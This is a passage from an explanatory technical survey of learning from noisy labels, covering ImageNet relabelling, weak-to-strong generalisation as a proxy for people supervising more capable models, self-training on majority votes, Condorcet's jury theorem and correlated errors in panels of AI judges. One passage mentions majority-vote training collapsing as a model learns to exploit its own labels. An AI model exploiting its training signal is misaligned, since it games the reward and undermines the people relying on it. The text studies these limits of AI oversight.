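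The new labels may also have missed errors that the networks shared with the original labels. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without asking anyone when all six models agreed with it, which happened for about half of the images. If every model had learned from the original labels to call grey huskies wolves, the new labels would have kept that mistake. For animals, the researchers counted the original label as a sixth vote alongside the human votes, because untrained people often can't identify species.

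"Are we done with ImageNet?" found clear evidence that networks learn the biases of the labelling process. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A network that picked at random among the right answers would match the original label for 29.9% of these pictures. NoisyStudent matched it for 71.1%, so it had learned which of several correct answers the original labels tended to give. This raises the score on the original labels without making the network better at recognising objects. Among the older half of the networks, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the paper's new labels, compared with 0.51 among the newer half.

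### When the test set has the same mistakes

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that the same procedure produced ImageNet's training and validation sets, so their systematic problems should be similar. A network that learns a mistake from the training set can then raise its measured accuracy by repeating it on the validation set.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set again, using trained annotators who studied related classes together. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a North American snake that looks almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from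 untrained people would hardly have helped. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for such fine distinctions.

They scored EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, against the corrected labels:

| Validation images | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All images that show an ImageNet class | 91.4% | 77.6% |
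| Original label wrong, one class in the picture | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Original label wrong, several classes in the picture | 29.8% | 40.2% |

EVA-02 was far more accurate overall but less accurate where the original label was wrong. It also often gave the same wrong answer as the original label. It matched the original labels on about 43,940 images but was right on only about 42,570 of the images whose original label was correct, so at least 1,370 or so of its matches must be with wrong labels. That is about a third of the 4,150 images in the last two rows. Networks don't normally train on validation images, so EVA-02 probably didn't memorise these labels. Some of the matches may be mistakes it would have made anyway, since a wrong label often names something that looks similar.

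The original labels also exaggerated EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4, which was 18.8 points with the original labels and 13.7 points with the corrected ones. Part of the change comes from accepting any of several right answers.

New photographs don't solve the problem if researchers collect and label them in the old way. ImageNetV2, a later test set, closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the corrected labels 4.7% of the time on ImageNet and with the existing labels 11.2% of the time on ImageNetV2. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference implies at least 436 wrong labels among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images.

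## Can a strong model outdo the labels of a weaker one?

Developers often train one model on labels that another model produced, because this is much cheaper than paying people. Errors in these labels are harder to overcome than random noise. A model that always returns its top answer gives the same label every time it sees the same input, so if it mislabels an input, the probability of that wrong label given the input is 100%. A student model that learned the labels perfectly would copy every mistake. To do better, the student needs something besides the labels, such as what it has already learned from other data.

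### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large study of this problem at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

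$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

One of the paper's experiments took its labels from AlexNet, an early image network that classified 56.6% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a stronger network trained without labels. The student reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a PGR of about 42%.

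The main experiments used language models related to GPT-4. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. In the reward-modelling task, the models predicted which of several chatbot replies people would prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
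| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but usually fell well short of the ceiling. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size.

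### Copying the teacher's mistakes

The students must have copied some of their teachers' errors, because they agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. The fall can't have come from memorising individual labels, so the student must have been learning the pattern of its teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to do so.

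Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. In one experiment, teacher and student were linear classifiers on the same features, but the teacher could use only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student did far better than its labels. When they added random flips to a teacher's labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy of the original teacher.

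In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it. They warn that their main results may be too optimistic because their students had little practice at predicting small models' mistakes, whereas a model trained on human text may be very good at predicting people's.

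### When the student cannot represent the errors

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gain geometrically. Suppose the task is to predict a number. Write $y$ for the true value, $t$ for the teacher's prediction and $s$ for the student's. The student picks the function closest to the teacher's predictions from a convex set, which is a set that contains every weighted average of its members. If the set also contains the true function, then

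$$\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(t-y)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-t)^2.$$

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem, in which the student's function is the projection of the teacher's onto the set of functions the student can learn.

For example, two film reviews might express the same opinion in different words and both deserve a score of 5. The student's features capture only the opinion, so it has to give both reviews the same score. The best fit is the average of the teacher's two scores.

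| Teacher's scores | Student's score for both | Teacher's squared error | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The student copies only the part of the teacher's error that is the same across the reviews, not the part that varies between them. If the student could also use the wording of the reviews, it would fit the teacher's scores exactly and be no more accurate than the teacher.

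Anyone can measure misfit without correct labels, but it equals a gain only if the student can represent the truth. Suppose the reviews deserved 3 and 7 and the teacher scored them correctly. The same student would give both a 5, and the misfit of 4 would be entirely the student's error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, criticises theories of this kind for often assuming that the student can represent the truth, without explaining why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy.

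### When correct labels outvote their neighbours

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) base their analysis on the structure of the data. Their teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative in the reverse case. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule by putting all its weight on those two words. A student with features from a pretrained language model treats paraphrases alike, so it can't easily copy the teacher's mistake on one review without also mislabelling paraphrases that the teacher labelled correctly.

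The theory measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones with a number $c$. If $c$ is 0.8, for instance, any half of the correctly labelled reviews has paraphrases among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate and $D$ the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a student that always gives paraphrases the same answer and fits the labels reasonably well,

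$$\text{student's error rate} \;\le\; D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

This guarantees an improvement when $D$ is below $1.5\,c\,\alpha$. Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ separately for each class:

| True class | Teacher's error | $c$ | Disagreement $D$ | $1.5\,c\,\alpha$ | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 25% | 35% |

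As the bound suggested, the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The result shows how the same student can correct a teacher's errors on one class while copying them on another, though the test covered only two classes and a real student doesn't treat all paraphrases alike.

These theorems are consistent with the worst-case lower bound for inputs whose most common label is wrong, because in their setting the student's features add information about which inputs belong together.

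### Which teachers help most

The research group EleutherAI found consistent weak-to-strong gains on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of its attempts to increase the gain failed, and only a version of the confidence term seemed to help consistently. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the student worse than its teachers when the data change between training and use.

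The similarity between teacher and student matters too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared how often the teacher and student made the same mistakes with how much the student gained. The correlation was −0.85, so students tended to gain more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. Much of this correlation arose because models with very different accuracy also tend to be dissimilar. Controlling for the accuracy gap reduced the correlation to −0.35. The study found that the teacher's labels both brought out what the student already knew and added knowledge it lacked.

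Theory from 2026 describes the same limit in simpler models. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a linear student copies the teacher's errors in the patterns it learns and filters out noise in the rest, but what the teacher can't represent limits the student's performance. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, and others under which it doesn't improve at all.

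One practical response is to use fewer of the teacher's labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and use the strong model's own answers as the labels for those questions. Their method beat competing ones on three benchmarks.

### Bad classifiers that make good teachers

As the cat experiment showed, a network that has memorised its wrong labels labels new inputs as if sampling from the noisy label distribution. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) prove in *Knowledge Distillation* that such a network can still be a good teacher if it reproduces that distribution on new inputs and the true class is the most common label. Its errors are then a minority among similar inputs, so a student trained on enough new data labelled by the network can average them out.

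A sampler also needs much less data than a good classifier. Suppose one input is labeled correctly 60% of the time. Copying a single observed label is enough to sample from that distribution, but finding the more common label reliably takes dozens of observations.

Kaplun and colleagues trained teachers on CIFAR-10 with 20% class-dependent noise, then had them label CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million similar images:

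| Source of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Vote of ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one picked at random for each image | 90.0% |
| Student of ten teachers, with labels decided by vote | 90.2% |

The student trained on a single teacher's labels was 5.5 points more accurate than that teacher, so the teacher's errors must have been scattered enough among similar images for the student to average out many of them. Labeling each image with a randomly chosen teacher worked almost as well as having the teachers vote, because the student did the averaging itself.

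### Training on the model's own majority vote

A language model can also train on labels it produces itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions from mathematics and science tests without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. The most common final answer becomes the label, and solutions that match it earn a reward. The next time the question comes up, the updated model writes new solutions, and the label is chosen again from those.

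Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 problem set. On GPQA, a science test, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Some of the gain may come from tidier answers. When a smaller model trained on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% and its solutions shrank to about a quarter of their original length.

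Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model exceeds its own training signal, which is true of the labels it started with but not of those it had by the end. On MATH-500, the untrained model's majority vote, which supplied the first labels, was right 66.4% of the time, while the trained model's single answers were right 83.4% of the time. But the labels also improved during training, and by the end the majority vote was right 85.2% of the time.

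The majority vote's improvement is still surprising, because only 37% of the first labels on AIME 2024 were right. Yet 92% of the rewards matched those that correct labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong label and so rightly earned no reward. The 92% overstates how useful the rewards were, though. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded solution is wrong, so the model can't learn the correct answers to those questions from their rewards.

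Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a model's improvement on a question comes from training on other questions. Each training step combines many questions, and in the models they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one model's first batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

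Wrong labels therefore do lasting damage only if they push the weights in a common direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label. In a large batch, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from correct labels, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the misdirected and correct pushes, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each kind aligns across questions. If the errors have nothing in common, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection vanishes, whatever the error rate. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors aligned no better than random rewards did. Flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on solution length destroyed it. Training on correct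 answers still produced a better model than training on majority votes. They expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions.

### When the majority is consistently wrong

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. If this question were the only influence on the model, training it on its majority vote would make the right answer less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

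*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested majority-vote training on 32 problems, nearly all chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers were right, yet the model improved on two other mathematics tests. The paper suggests that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and that larger training sets have different effects. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which majority-vote training helped at first and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels. Voting again doesn't correct a popular wrong answer, so *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking the answers with an outside tool.

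More capable models may not have such scattered errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with open-ended answers, the models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. A wrong majority would then have a larger share of the votes, and training would reward more wrong solutions.

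## When does a majority of fallible sources find the truth?

A majority vote produces good labels when the voters make different mistakes, but it reproduces mistakes that most of them share. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem on when a jury's majority is more reliable than its individual members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number $n$ of jurors choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right when more than half of the jurors are, so its accuracy is

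$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ jurors are right. For $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 60% of the time with one juror, 75.3% with 11 and 97.9% with 101. If $p$ is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%.

To see why, add two jurors to a jury of $2m-1$. They can change the verdict only if the original jurors split $m$ to $m-1$. Two right votes then rescue a wrong verdict, and two wrong votes overturn a right one. The net effect is

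$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = \binom{2m-1}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^m\, (2p-1).$$

The last factor is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. If each juror is right 40% of the time, every added pair makes the majority less accurate. Its accuracy falls from 40% with one juror to 24.7% with 11 and 2.1% with 101.

When each juror is right only slightly more than half the time, it takes a large jury to make the majority reliable. At $p = 0.51$, a majority of 1,001 jurors is right only 73.7% of the time. But Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that a majority of 100,000 such voters would be wrong only about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the theorem's assumptions, since no real electorate is that reliable.

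Determining whether voters' average accuracy is above or below one half takes information beyond their votes. Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, then under the theorem's assumptions the voters' average accuracy must be either 0.60 or 0.40.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority of a very large jury is almost certain to be right even if some jurors are more accurate than others, as long as they are better than chance on average. But when jurors differ in accuracy, a bigger jury can be worse than a smaller one. If two jurors who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, unless the better juror's vote counts for more.

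### More than two answers

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to votes with any number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter independently chooses option $j$ with probability $p_j$. If voters are more likely to choose the right option than any other, it is also the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. This can hold even when each voter is wrong most of the time, because the wrong votes can be split among several options.

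The proof pairs each set of votes in which the right option wins with one in which its votes and a rival's are swapped, so that the rival wins by the same margin. The original set is more probable because the right option has more votes in it, and a vote for the right option is more probable than a vote for the rival. Summing over all the pairs shows that the right option is more likely to win than the rival.

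List and Goodin calculated how often the right answer wins outright, with ties counted as failures:

| Chance of each answer, right one first | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 66.4% | 98.7% | About 100% |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 51.2% | 87.3% | About 100% |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 47.6% |

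Voters are equally accurate in the second and third rows, but the vote does better in the third because the most common wrong answer gets fewer votes. The effect is even larger when each voter is right 51% of the time. A vote among 51 such voters is correct 55.7% of the time if there is only one wrong answer, and 97.2% of the time if their errors divide almost evenly between two.

The same condition determines whether the mode of the noisy labels is correct. If many people label one photograph independently, $p_j$ is the noisy posterior probability of label $j$, and the mode wins a large vote. With ten classes and 80% random errors, about 300 labels are enough for the true class to win more than 99% of the time.

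Both a jury and a network that pools the labels of similar photographs need errors that are independent from one vote to the next.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

Suppose that each voter is right with probability $p$, and that the correlation between any two voters' being right is $r$. The share of voters who are right still averages $p$, but its variance is now

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

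If voters are independent, the correlation $r$ between their votes is zero. The variance of the share of right votes then shrinks towards zero as the number of voters $n$ grows, and the share approaches $p$, each voter's chance of being right. If $r$ is positive, the variance never falls below $r\,p(1-p)$, so even in a very large group the share varies between questions and drops below one half on some of them.

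The formula also gives an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would vary by the same amount:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.2, no group is worth more than five independent votes by this measure.

To find the majority's accuracy, we need a fuller description of how the errors are linked. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a one-factor model. Each voter $i$ has a score

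$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $W$ is common to all voters, $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to voter $i$ alone, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. The latent correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between two voters' scores. Voter $i$ is right when $Z_i$ is at most $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, so each voter is right with probability $p$. One can think of $W$ as the part of a question's difficulty that affects everyone.

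For a given value of $W$, the voters are independent, and each is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,W}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

Condorcet's theorem then applies to each value of $W$ separately. A very large majority is right if this probability is above one half and wrong if it is below. It is above one half when $W$ is less than $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$, so the majority's accuracy over all questions approaches

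$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this is $\Phi(0.2533/0.5477) = \Phi(0.463)$, or about 68%:

| Voters, each right 60% of the time | Independent | Latent correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 67.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 67.8% |

In this case, a latent correlation of 0.3 produces a correlation $r$ of only about 0.19 between votes scored as right or wrong. The effective number of votes then can't exceed 5.2. A majority of five independent voters would be right 68.3% of the time, close to the limit in the table.

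Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, under this model, the same limit applies to even the best possible method of combining the votes when voters are equally accurate and equally correlated and both answers are equally common. We can tell from the votes which answer the group favors, but not whether this is a question on which the group tends to be wrong.

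### Opinion leaders

The average correlation isn't enough to predict how well a group will do. In a model from 1989 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability $c$ and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone, the leader included, has the same accuracy $p$. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability $(1-c)p$. A large majority can therefore overrule a mistaken leader only if

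$$c < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

For $p = 0.6$, the threshold is one sixth. If followers copy the leader 15% of the time, the majority of a very large group is almost always right. If they copy the leader 20% of the time, the majority almost always matches the leader and is right only about 60% of the time, no better than a single voter.

The correlation between two followers is $c^2$, which is only 0.04 when they copy the leader 20% of the time. In the one-factor model, a very large majority with the same correlation would reach 84% accuracy. The followers do worse because, when the leader is wrong, each of them becomes slightly more likely to be wrong than right, which makes the majority of a large group almost certain to be wrong.

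Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can still beat its average member when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough. For a very large group, the variance formula gives a simple version of this condition. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most $V/(V + (p-\tfrac12)^2)$, where $V = r\,p(1-p)$. This is below a single voter's error rate when

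$$r < \left(\frac{p - \tfrac12}{p}\right)^2.$$

The bound on the correlation $r$ is 0.028 for voters who are right 60% of the time, 0.14 at 80% and 0.20 at 90%. If we know only $r$ about how the errors are linked, no higher bound is safe, because above this one an opinion leader whom everyone copies with probability $\sqrt{r}$ would remove the benefit of voting entirely. When errors are linked in this way, even a small correlation can therefore remove the benefit for weak voters.

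Estlund argued in 1994 that opinion leaders are less of a threat than they seem, because influence doesn't automatically destroy independence and deferring to a leader can make both individual voters and the group more accurate. The copying model supports part of this. If voters who are right 60% of the time copy, on 15% of questions, a leader who is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises to 63%. They are still right 51% of the time when the leader is wrong, so a very large majority remains reliable, but only while deference is limited.

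### Jurors who share the same evidence

Votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other common causes, including shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room.

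*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share evidence. In Condorcet's version, the facts of the case affect each vote separately, whereas in this model they affect the votes only through a body of evidence that all the jurors see. Dietrich and List proved that, as the jury grows, the accuracy of the majority then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

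Suppose the evidence points to the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of cases. Adding jurors corrects individual misreadings, so the majority's accuracy climbs towards 90% but never passes it. When the evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict, because it reads the evidence more reliably.

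The second result concerns proof beyond reasonable doubt. If half of all defendants are guilty and a conviction requires 95% certainty, no jury in this example can reach that certainty, even if ten thousand jurors vote unanimously to convict. Their unanimity makes it nearly certain that the evidence points to guilt, but evidence that points to guilt is right only 90% of the time.

The grey huskies that every annotator mistakes for wolves are a case of this kind, because the annotators all see the same misleading picture.

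### A weaker theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann accept these objections and defend a more modest theorem. They hold fixed everything that could affect several voters at once, such as the evidence, shared theories and the weather, and call this set of circumstances a "problem". For a given problem, the remaining differences between voters are independent, provided that voters don't influence each other directly.

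This makes independence easier to assume but accuracy harder. People may be right about most of the questions they face, yet few would probably be right about a case with a convincing lying witness. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy half of problems and 49% of the time on the hard half. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it is right on all the easy problems and wrong on all the hard ones.

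Their theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, for every margin, problems on which voters' accuracy is that far above one half are at least as common as problems on which it is that far below. For example, problems with an accuracy of 0.7 must be at least as common as problems with an accuracy of 0.3. Under this condition, a larger group is never less reliable than a smaller one. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which voters' accuracy is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

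One of their illustrations shows how modest the improvement can be:

| Voters' accuracy on the problem | Share of problems | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | Right |
| 80% | 20% | Right |
| 60% | 35% | Right |
| 40% | 20% | Wrong |
| 20% | 10% | Wrong |
| 0% | 5% | Wrong |

A single voter is right on 57% of these problems, and a majority of an unlimited number of voters is right on 65%. To exceed 65%, the group would have to turn hard problems into easy ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore see a larger role for discussion and education than Condorcet's classical theorem implies. Under that theorem, discussion seems dangerous because it makes votes dependent, and education hardly matters because a large crowd is almost infallible without it.

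This condition is an assumption about which questions come up. A quiz made up of popular misconceptions would violate it, and a bigger crowd would then do worse than a smaller one.

In the theory of noisy labels, each input, such as a photograph, is a problem in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense. The labelers' accuracy on that input is the noisy posterior probability of its true class. With two classes, the hard problems are the inputs whose most common label is wrong.

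### Language models as jurors

Developers often have several language models vote on whether an answer is good, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the votes in such a panel are. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

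The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones, and no number of judges with this average correlation could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. Kohli estimated by simulation that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

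Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Established methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, even when Kohli used correct answers to set the weights.

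Some of the shared errors may arise because the models interpret the task differently than people do. Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the models as a group answered "contradiction" far more often than people did. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The simulation also measured a question's difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed about it, so it counts shared errors on questions that are easy for people but hard for models as correlation. The cause of the shared errors makes no difference to someone who relies on the panel.

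Correlated errors matter most when a panel is unanimous. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what unanimity is worth when $K$ advisers are independent and the question has two possible answers. Their agreed answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}.$$

If ten independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their answer is 99.98% likely to be right when they all agree, but they would all agree on fewer than 3% of questions. When mediocre advisers agree unanimously more often than that, their errors may be linked, although it can also mean that the questions were easy. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

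Models often fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most popular answer among the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kohli reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared over 350 language models and found that they agreed on their wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

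The majority vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average of the 15 models, which was 74.6%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but this is true only in comparison with the best model. The weakest models were right less than 60% of the time, and their votes counted as much as those of the strongest, which can lower a majority's accuracy even when errors are uncorrelated. Manrique and colleagues also infer that the group in some sense knew the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence, since 15 independent random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

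Li and Hai estimated latent correlations directly from 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models voted to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. If every model were right 80% of the time and every pair had this correlation, the majority vote of an unlimited panel would be right 86% of the time. But correlations varied widely between pairs. By the same calculation, over most of the measured range, the majority vote would leave between 21% and 90% of a single model's errors uncorrected.

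Even when a panel's members make correlated errors, changing its voting rule can help if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, if approving a faulty program is worse than rejecting a sound one, the panel should require more than a simple majority to approve. Li and Hai used half of their questions to choose the required number of votes and the other half to test it, under several weightings of the two mistakes. Taking the weightings into account, but treating the models as independent, reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it by roughly another 3% of the original loss.

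In these tests, a vote of three answers from the same model was barely better than one answer, and the median latent correlation between a model's repeated answers was 1.00. Yet when Zuo and colleagues took a majority vote among one model's repeated answers to the MATH-500 problems, the result was far more accurate than the model's single answers, even before training. The plurality theorem suggests a reason for the difference. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all of a model's mistakes are votes for that answer. A mathematics problem has many wrong answers, and if the mistakes are scattered among them, the right answer can win with well under half of the votes.

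## What does the theory predict for text written by people?

A language model learns from text by many authors, so what it learns depends on the same conditions as the outcome of a crowd's vote. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. That text is the input, the token is the label, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as in the photograph experiments.

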